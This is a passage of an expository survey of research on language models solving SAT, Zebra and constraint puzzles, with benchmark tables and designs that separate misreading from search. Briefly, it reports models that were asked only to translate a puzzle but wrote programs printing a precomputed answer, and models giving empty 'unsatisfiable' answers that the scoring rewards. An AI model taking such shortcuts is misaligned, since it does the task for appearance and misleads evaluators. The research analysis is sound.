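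Training on all types shrank the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest types from 18.2 points to 4.5. Worst-case difficulty therefore didn't set a firm limit on accuracy for puzzles of this size. It describes how the effort needed to solve the worst puzzles grows with size, and the puzzles here had at most 16 different nouns. The model also failed to generalize to larger puzzles, with accuracy on the easiest type dropping to between 71% and 75% when there were more nouns than in training.

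Madusanka and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without special training. The type of sentence made much less difference to it, but its accuracy still fell as the number of variables rose. They suggest the larger search space and the longer text as reasons, but their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Zebra puzzles and newer models

In Zebra puzzles, the search space grows much faster than the text. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles for *ZebraLogic*, ranging from two houses with two attributes each to six houses with six. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ ways to fill in the grid, so the number rises from 4 to more than 10¹⁷. The average puzzle has only 10.4 clues, each written from a template.

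Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, later ran the same puzzles on several open models. The table gives the percentage of completely correct grids, by number of possible grids. The last two rows come from the later study, which limited each answer to 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Below 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Above 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
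| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every model declines, and size alone does not protect against it. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and solved none of the largest puzzles.

Repeated attempts suggest that GPT-4o could read the medium-sized puzzles. It solved 19.6% of them on a single attempt, but when Lin and colleagues let it try 128 times, it solved 92.9% at least once. If it had consistently misread the clues, every attempt would have failed. On the largest puzzles, 128 attempts raised the share solved only from 0.5% to 7.0%.

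Lin and colleagues also counted the conflicts the solver Z3 encountered on each puzzle. Accuracy fell as conflicts increased, and most models struggled above about 20. Up to about 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 reasoning tokens per conflict, but beyond 30 the number of tokens levelled off. Verma, however, found that solver difficulty did not predict accuracy on formulas of similar size. The two results are compatible because Zebra puzzles with more conflicts also tend to be bigger, so the conflict count may partly reflect puzzle size.

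A cleaner test would compare puzzles that have the same number of cells but different numbers of possible grids. Three houses with four attributes and four houses with three attributes both give 12 cells, but the first puzzle has 1,296 possible grids and the second has 13,824. If accuracy differed much between two such puzzles with the same number of clues, the amount of text could hardly be the reason.

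Reading the clues can still cause failures when there are very few possible grids to search. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added five red herrings, clues that don't help with the solution, to each puzzle. GPT-4o mini solved only 36% of the 2×3 puzzles, which have at most a few dozen possible grids, and o3-mini solved 42% of the 4×5 puzzles. These results include no matching scores without red herrings, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty the red herrings caused.

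#### Running out of room

The two Qwen models in the table differ mainly in their training, yet the one trained to reason at length did far worse. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have led it to focus on irrelevant details. The 4,096-token limit is a simpler explanation. In the earlier tests, o1-preview used an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, so a similar model would often have run out of tokens before reaching an answer.

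Even with a larger token limit, the models solved almost none of the bigger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues made 400 new puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes, and allowed 30,720 tokens. The reasoning version of Qwen3 solved 1.25% of them and the other version 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached the limit on every puzzle without giving a solution. Unfinished answers show that a search takes many tokens when a model has to write out each step, but they don't show that the model would have failed with a higher limit.

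All of these are small or older models. When Skaisgiris and colleagues checked the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026, the best score was still 91.7%, by a version of o3-mini from January 2025. This is probably because few people have submitted newer models rather than because none could do better.

*MathConstraint* (2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on combinatorial problems whose answers a program can verify. Some can be stated in a sentence or two at any size, so a larger version is hardly any longer to read. One is to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. None of the 12 models exceeded 67% on this problem, even on the higher of the two scores the benchmark lists for each model. On its pigeonhole problems, 11 of the 12 scored 100%. The sequence scores move in steps of about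 one-twelfth, which suggests only a dozen test cases, too few to rank the models. Llama 3.3 70B, at 58%, even scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7, at 50%.

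## Translating the puzzle first and giving the search to a solver

Longer puzzles take more reading and more search, so a lower score on them rarely shows which of the two the model failed at. Giving the search to a solver is one way to find out, because any wrong answer must then come from the model's translation.

Engineers first used this arrangement to get more answers right. In SatLM, a 2023 method, a language model turns a problem into logical statements and, as Skaisgiris and colleagues describe it, leaves all the planning and execution to the solver. Researchers can also use the arrangement to help diagnose failures, by comparing its results with the model's attempts to solve the same puzzles without the solver.

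### Four tests on the same instances

A full experiment gives the model four tests:

| Test | What the model receives | What the model does | Who searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The story | Finds the solution | The model |
| Formula | The correct clauses | Finds the solution | The model |
| Translation | The story | Writes down the clauses | A solver |
| Own clauses | The clauses it wrote in the translation test | Finds the solution | The model |

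For the own-clauses test, the model starts a new conversation without the story, so it can't go back and reread it.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 instances in the formula test and 60 in the story test. These scores give a format gap of 20 points but no reason for it. Suppose also that the solver gets 90 right answers from the model's clauses, while the model gets 72 from the same clauses. Three comparisons now help to explain the scores:

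| Scores compared | What differs | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Formula (80) and own clauses (72) | Whether the clauses are correct | 8 |
| Own clauses (72) and story (60) | Whether the model writes out all the clauses before it searches | 12 |
| Translation (90) and own clauses (72) | Whether a solver or the model searches | 18 |

Mistranslated clauses explain 8 of the 20 points. The other 12 arise because the model solves puzzles less accurately when it works from the story's wording, even though it can usually extract the clauses when asked to do only that. The translation test alone would not have shown this.

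None of the four tests separates misreading from assumptions brought in from outside the puzzle, such as that Ben comes if Ana does. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the model's clauses with the originals one by one. A missing clause or a reversed sign suggests misreading, while a clause that isn't in the story suggests an outside assumption.

### Multiplying reading by solving

The simplest account of a score on stories is a product:

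story accuracy = chance of reading every clause correctly × chance of solving the puzzle after that

If a model reads each clause correctly with probability r, and errors are independent, it reads all m clauses correctly with probability rᵐ. The largest puzzles in *SATQuest* have 64 clauses. With r = 0.99, the model reads all of them correctly with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53% of the time. If it then solves 80% of the puzzles it has read correctly, its accuracy on stories is 0.53 × 0.80, or about 42%.

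The smallest puzzles in *SATQuest* have 12 clauses. The same model reads these without error about 89% of the time and solves about 71% of them. If it solves 80% of the formulas at both sizes, the gap between formulas and stories is 9 points on the small puzzles and 38 on the large ones, even though it reads each sentence equally well at both sizes. A gap that widens with puzzle size therefore does not prove that the stories interfere with search.

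The same calculation can also be run backwards, to estimate the misreading rate per clause from the drop in accuracy. QwQ-32B found solutions to 85% of the formulas in *SATQuest* and 39% of the Story puzzles. If misreading caused the whole drop, the model read about 46% of the stories without error. In puzzles of 12 to 64 clauses, a misreading rate of only about 2% per clause would produce that result, assuming that QwQ-32B solves formulas of every size equally often.

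### Why the product can mislead

The answer can still be right when the model misreads a clause. If a puzzle has one solution, that solution makes at least one literal true in each three-literal clause, which it can do in seven ways. Reversing the sign of one literal excludes only one of these seven combinations, while reading "or" as "and" excludes six.

These two mistakes have very different effects at the same error rate. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of misreading each of 64 clauses, and the seven combinations are equally likely. The original solution still satisfies the translation in about 91% of the stories if the mistakes are reversed signs, but in only about 58% if the model writes "and" for "or". Even when the original solution still works, the solver may return a wrong answer, because a clause with a reversed sign also admits assignments that the original excludes.

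Errors also tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can easily affect many clauses. A model that takes "crunchy" to mean false in a cookie story will reverse every sign. Suppose the model reads 19 out of 20 stories perfectly but misreads a fifth of the clauses in the twentieth. It still misreads 1% of all clauses, but it reads 95% of the stories without error instead of 53%.

Averaging over puzzles of different sizes also introduces error. Suppose a model reads 90% of the short puzzles correctly and solves 90% of those, but reads only 50% of the long ones correctly and solves 30% of those. With equal numbers of each, the average chances are 70% for reading and 60% for solving, and their product is 42%. The true accuracy is 48%, because the puzzles that are easier to read are also easier to solve. Researchers should therefore apply the formula separately to each size.

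The most serious problem is that a model interprets the puzzle and searches for a solution in the same text. It returns to the clauses many times while it tries out values, and each time it may misread one it understood before. In one case from the DIMACS transcripts in *SATQuest*, DeepSeek-R1 stated the rule for clauses correctly and later broke it. Copying out a long story also leaves fewer tokens for the search. But searching can also correct a misreading, since a contradiction may lead the model to reread a sentence it misunderstood.

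In the invented example, multiplying the translation and formula scores gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. The model scores 72% on the own-clauses test, where it translates the puzzle before searching for a solution, but 60% on the story test, where it does both at once. The product therefore overestimates accuracy on the story test, which it was supposed to explain.

### Restaurant menus with and without a solver

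Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, ran three of the four tests with GPT-4 Turbo. They generated 60,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables and three literals per clause, then used about 6,000 of them. In the story version, a group of people order food, and each person stands for one clause. Jay likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie, so he is content if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille, or leaves out pie. In the formula version, the model reads lists of integers such as [-3, 1, -4], which look like DIMACS rows without the closing 0. In the translation test, the model turns the story into a formula, and the solver MiniSat searches for a solution.

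Near the phase transition, where random formulas are hardest, GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 10% of the puzzles by itself, with little difference between menus and integers. With the solver, it came close to 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables, so nearly all of its failures on the menus must have come from search. A puzzle with 10 variables has about 43 clauses at the transition, so even if "close to 100%" meant only 95%, no more than about one clause in 800 could have had a translation error that spoiled the answer.

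The menus were easy to translate, however. Every line follows the same pattern, and Hazra and colleagues explained in the translation prompt when a person is content. The model could also keep the dishes' names instead of numbering them. The researchers point out in their 2025 update that a simple program could do the same translation, and that ambiguous language may be much harder. When o3 rewrote brainteasers as competition problems, it omitted something from 6 of 30.

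#### Newer models without the solver

That update, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on about 5,000 formulas. The solver experiment used only GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't show how much a reasoning model would gain from a solver. DeepSeek-R1 had less to gain, because it did better near the transition than the other four models did on the easy puzzles.

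All the models did worst near the transition and recovered when there were more clauses. We would expect this pattern if the models were limited by search, but the scoring may have contributed to it. The prompts include an instruction to give an empty answer if a puzzle has no solution. In one example from the appendix, a model writes that solving such a large formula by hand is unfeasible and then gives the empty answer. This counts as "unsatisfiable", which is nearly always right when there are many clauses, so a model that answers this way on long puzzles will seem to recover.

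Among satisfiable puzzles, the models without reasoning training were more accurate when a larger share of the possible assignments were solutions, both near the transition and away from it. Having more solutions doesn't make a puzzle easier to read, so this suggests that these models had trouble with the search. The evidence isn't conclusive, because puzzles with more solutions usually have fewer clauses, and misreading a clause in them is less likely to rule out every solution. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

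Hazra and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its search on formulas resembled a solver's, including the backtracking, though it still made reading errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses. Its search was less orderly on menus. The researchers suggest that it had trouble turning the menu into clauses and might have handled the clauses themselves better.

If they are right, DeepSeek-R1 should solve more menus in the own-clauses test, where it first writes them out as a formula, but they did not run that test. They also print only failures as examples, which may make the model seem worse at handling menus than it usually is.

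### When models solve more puzzles than they can translate

Despite the near-perfect translations of menus, models should not always hand the search to a solver. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found this in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, using 100 puzzles from each of four sets: calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and Zebra puzzles. Six models, including GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, either answered directly or wrote a program. The program was either ordinary Python, which had to do its own search, or code that passed the constraints to the solver Z3. If the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

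Answering directly worked better than writing a program in about two-thirds of the 24 pairings of a model with a puzzle set. The count is 15 in the abstract, but the figures in the results section add up to 16 (12 of the 16 pairings for the reasoning models and 4 of the 8 for the others).

This is consistent with the results on menus, because a solver helps when a model translates better than it searches. GPT-4 Turbo failed on nine out of ten hard formulas, so almost any usable translation was an improvement. The reasoning models could already solve many of the scheduling puzzles, and errors in their programs could easily outweigh the solver's benefit. This was clearest in trip planning, where direct answers consistently did better.

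Models also did worse on larger puzzles when they wrote programs. In 10 of 12 comparisons, accuracy with Python on the puzzles with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on those with the fewest, even with revisions. Multiplying reading accuracy by solving accuracy predicts part of this decline, because a longer puzzle has more constraints to get wrong.

The results also show that a model can understand a puzzle and still fail to translate it. Suppose a model solves 80 puzzles directly but only 60 through a program. It must have solved at least 20 puzzles directly that it couldn't turn into a working program. Lucky guesses could account for a few, though a whole travel plan is hard to guess. This is a strong objection to treating the translation test as a pure measure of reading, because writing a correct program is a separate skill.

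Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs by hand and attributed most of the errors in meaning (95% for Qwen3-32B) to constraints that the model had defined wrongly. One program, for example, treated a start time as an end time. The researchers regard such mistakes as failures to extract information from the text, but the faulty code doesn't show whether the model misread the sentence or read it correctly and then mixed up its variables.

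#### Programs that contain only the answer

Some models also solved the puzzles when they were supposed to only translate them. The researchers classified 160 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while formalising the puzzles. Fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's texts, and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's, were mainly about code. In many of the others, the model searched for a solution first, trying out possibilities and backtracking.

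Occasionally the model then wrote a program that only printed the answer it had found, with no constraints or search. In such cases the solver contributes nothing, and the score again measures the model's own search. For the four-test design, it is therefore safer to have the model write clauses than a program, and to inspect those clauses as well as run them.

### One solver and two modelling languages

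If writing is a separate skill, a model's score should change with the language it writes in, even when the text and the solver stay the same. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* provides such a comparison. Three models wrote programs for 100 constraint problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, and each program then had to solve many instances of its problem, 4,577 in all. One version was Python code for the solver OR-Tools. Another was in MiniZinc, a language made for describing constraints, and used the same solver. In a third version, the model wrote the whole search itself in plain Python. The percentages of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds were:

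| Program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python, own search | 29.1 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 43.9 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30.0 | 52.2 | 54.4 |

With the same descriptions and the same solver, the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when they wrote MiniZinc than when they wrote Python. Difficulty in understanding the problem can't explain this gap, because a model that could write the Python version had understood the description. GPT-4o's results on EHOP had similarly depended on the programming language.

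When the MiniZinc programs returned a solution, it was correct 89% to 92% of the time, compared with 84% to 89% for Python. The MiniZinc programs still scored lower than the Python programs because they returned fewer solutions. Most missing solutions in the study were due to timeouts, so a program could describe a problem correctly but in a way that took the solver too long. A solver finishes random SAT puzzles with 10 or 20 variables almost instantly, so they avoid this problem.

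#### What counts as a mistranslation

The researchers also investigated why Python programs with OR-Tools returned wrong solutions. They audited 750 of the 837 cases in which a solution broke the rules of the original problem, and all 750 were mistranslations. This is not very surprising, because the solver only returns assignments that satisfy the program's constraints. If an assignment breaks the real rules, the error must be in those constraints or in how the program reports the result.

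The types of error are more informative:

| Error | Share of the audited cases |
|---|---|
| The model left out one or two constraints from a long description | 38% |
| The program's output didn't match what the checker expected | 36% |
| The model took the problem for a better-known one | 16% |
| The model misread a special value in the data, such as a 0 that stands for something other than zero | 10% |

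More than a third of the cases came from the form of the answer, not from the conditions of the puzzle. The 16% came from what the model already knew rather than from careless reading. For example, a model that saw a purchasing problem with a travelling buyer used the standard method for a round trip. The exact shares are uncertain, however, because all the cases came from 12 problems and one faulty program could fail on dozens of instances.

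Mistranslations of this kind were also a minority of all failures. The 837 cases were about 6% of the three models' 13,731 attempts with Python and OR-Tools, while about 29% of the attempts produced no usable solution. When the problems are large, a low score on a translation test can therefore have little to do with misreading.

The researchers also tried asking for faster programs. Typical speeds hardly improved, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. One cause was that the model added limits on the solution without proving them. Such a limit works like an extra clause and can exclude the right answer. The prompt in an experiment on reading should therefore ask only for a faithful translation.

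### Zebra puzzles with one function call per clue

Researchers can also make the translation easier for the model. In the system that Skaisgiris and colleagues built for Zebra puzzles, the model lists the houses and their attributes, then picks a ready-made function for each clue, such as one for "directly left of", instead of writing a program. The software adds the rules that always apply, such as the rule that nobody owns two pets.

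The solver treats the puzzle as an exact cover problem, in which the options chosen from a list must together cover every item exactly once. With three houses, the clue "the dog is directly left of the cat" has two options, which place the dog and cat in houses 1 and 2 or in houses 2 and 3. The solver must choose one option for every clue and fill every cell of the grid without putting the same attribute in two houses.

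This table compares direct answers with translation for Qwen3 models of different sizes. It shows the percentage of puzzles solved, without any chance to correct the translation. Small puzzles have fewer than 1,000 possible grids and large ones more than 10 billion:

| Parameters | Small, direct | Small, translated | Large, direct | Large, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
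| 1.7 billion | 92.8 | 51.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 98.4 | 95.0 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 14 billion | 99.1 | 97.5 | 0 | 83.0 |
| 30 billion | 99.1 | 97.8 | 0 | 81.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter model solved none of the large puzzles by itself, but it translated 83% of them well enough for the solver to find the right grid, so reading the clues was not the obstacle on at least those 83%. The two smallest models show the opposite pattern. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 92.8% of the small puzzles directly but only 51.6% through translation, so on about 41% it must have understood the clues, or guessed well, and still failed to produce correct function calls.

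Token limits make the advantage of translation on large puzzles uncertain. According to the paper's main text, every model call had a limit of 4,096 tokens, but according to an appendix, only direct answers did. If the appendix is right, the comparison favoured translation. Results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that the limit applied to translations as well as direct answers. On its first attempt at translation, it solved only 8% of the large puzzles, but it solved 86% of some even larger ones with a limit of 30,720 tokens. Some models thus ran out of tokens even when they only had to translate, and a direct search would probably have needed more.

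#### Using the solver's result to correct the translation

Each Zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so the system can detect some errors without knowing the answer. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the model has to change at least one of its function calls. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, this check raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 95.0%.

Such feedback is useful in practice, but it makes the translation test harder to interpret because the solver's results help the model correct its reading. Only the first translation shows how well the model read the text. The check also misses a misread clue that leads to a different unique solution, and it isn't available for SAT puzzles that may have several solutions or none.

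#### The last 21 failures

The best model in the study, Devstral Small 2, solved all but 21 of the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues traced 18 of these failures to the language model. In six cases it wrote no function calls at all, and in ten it invented something or made the calls incorrectly. In one example it translated the clues but left out the call that sets up the houses. The other two of the 18 puzzles contained ambiguous clues. The last three failures came from software that lost part of a correct solution when converting it back into a grid. At least 9 of the 21 failures, the six without any calls and the three conversion errors, did not come from misreading a clue.

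One of the ambiguous puzzles has a category of pets, with a cat and a dog, and a category of animals, with a cat and a horse. A clue mentions "the person who has a cat". The model took this to mean the animal, but the answer key requires the pet. The clues as printed have a solution on the model's reading, although the researchers say that reading made them contradict each other. In that solution, Arnold has the cat as his animal and the dog as his pet, while Eric has the horse as his animal and the cat as his pet. Each reading gives exactly one solution, so the puzzle is at fault, and neither a solver nor a uniqueness check could have determined which solution the answer key accepts.

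### Telling misreading from miswriting

None of these studies includes the own-clauses test or measures writing errors separately. Both would be simple to add to an experiment with SAT puzzles. To estimate writing errors, researchers could have the model translate each instance twice into the same notation, once from the story and once from the list of template sentences. A template sentence such as "Ana comes or Ben comes" leaves almost nothing to interpret, so most mistakes in translating the list would be writing errors.

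Suppose a model correctly translates 95 of 100 lists of plain sentences, but only 80 of 100 stories. Errors in writing the formal version then account for about 5 of the 20 failures on the stories, and the other 15 come from the way the story presents the conditions. If the model had translated only 82 of the lists correctly, 80 correct stories would mean that it read them almost as well as plain sentences. The story's length could still cause some of the difference, so the list should include enough neutral text to make it as long as the story.

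The notation should also be as easy as possible to write. The model could write one line per condition using the names from the story, as in "not Ana or Cleo", and a program could convert the lines to DIMACS. This avoids errors in numbering the variables, programming the solver and converting the solution back into names.

Finally, the researchers should check the translated clauses, since a solver can find the right answer from a faulty translation. Testing whether the translation is logically equivalent to the original formula catches most errors, but it misses cases where the model solves the puzzle first and writes down only the answer. The four-clause dinner party has a single solution, so the three lines "Ana", "not Ben" and "Cleo" are equivalent to the original formula even though they translate none of its conditions. Puzzles with several solutions prevent this, because no single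 guest list is equivalent to all the conditions together.
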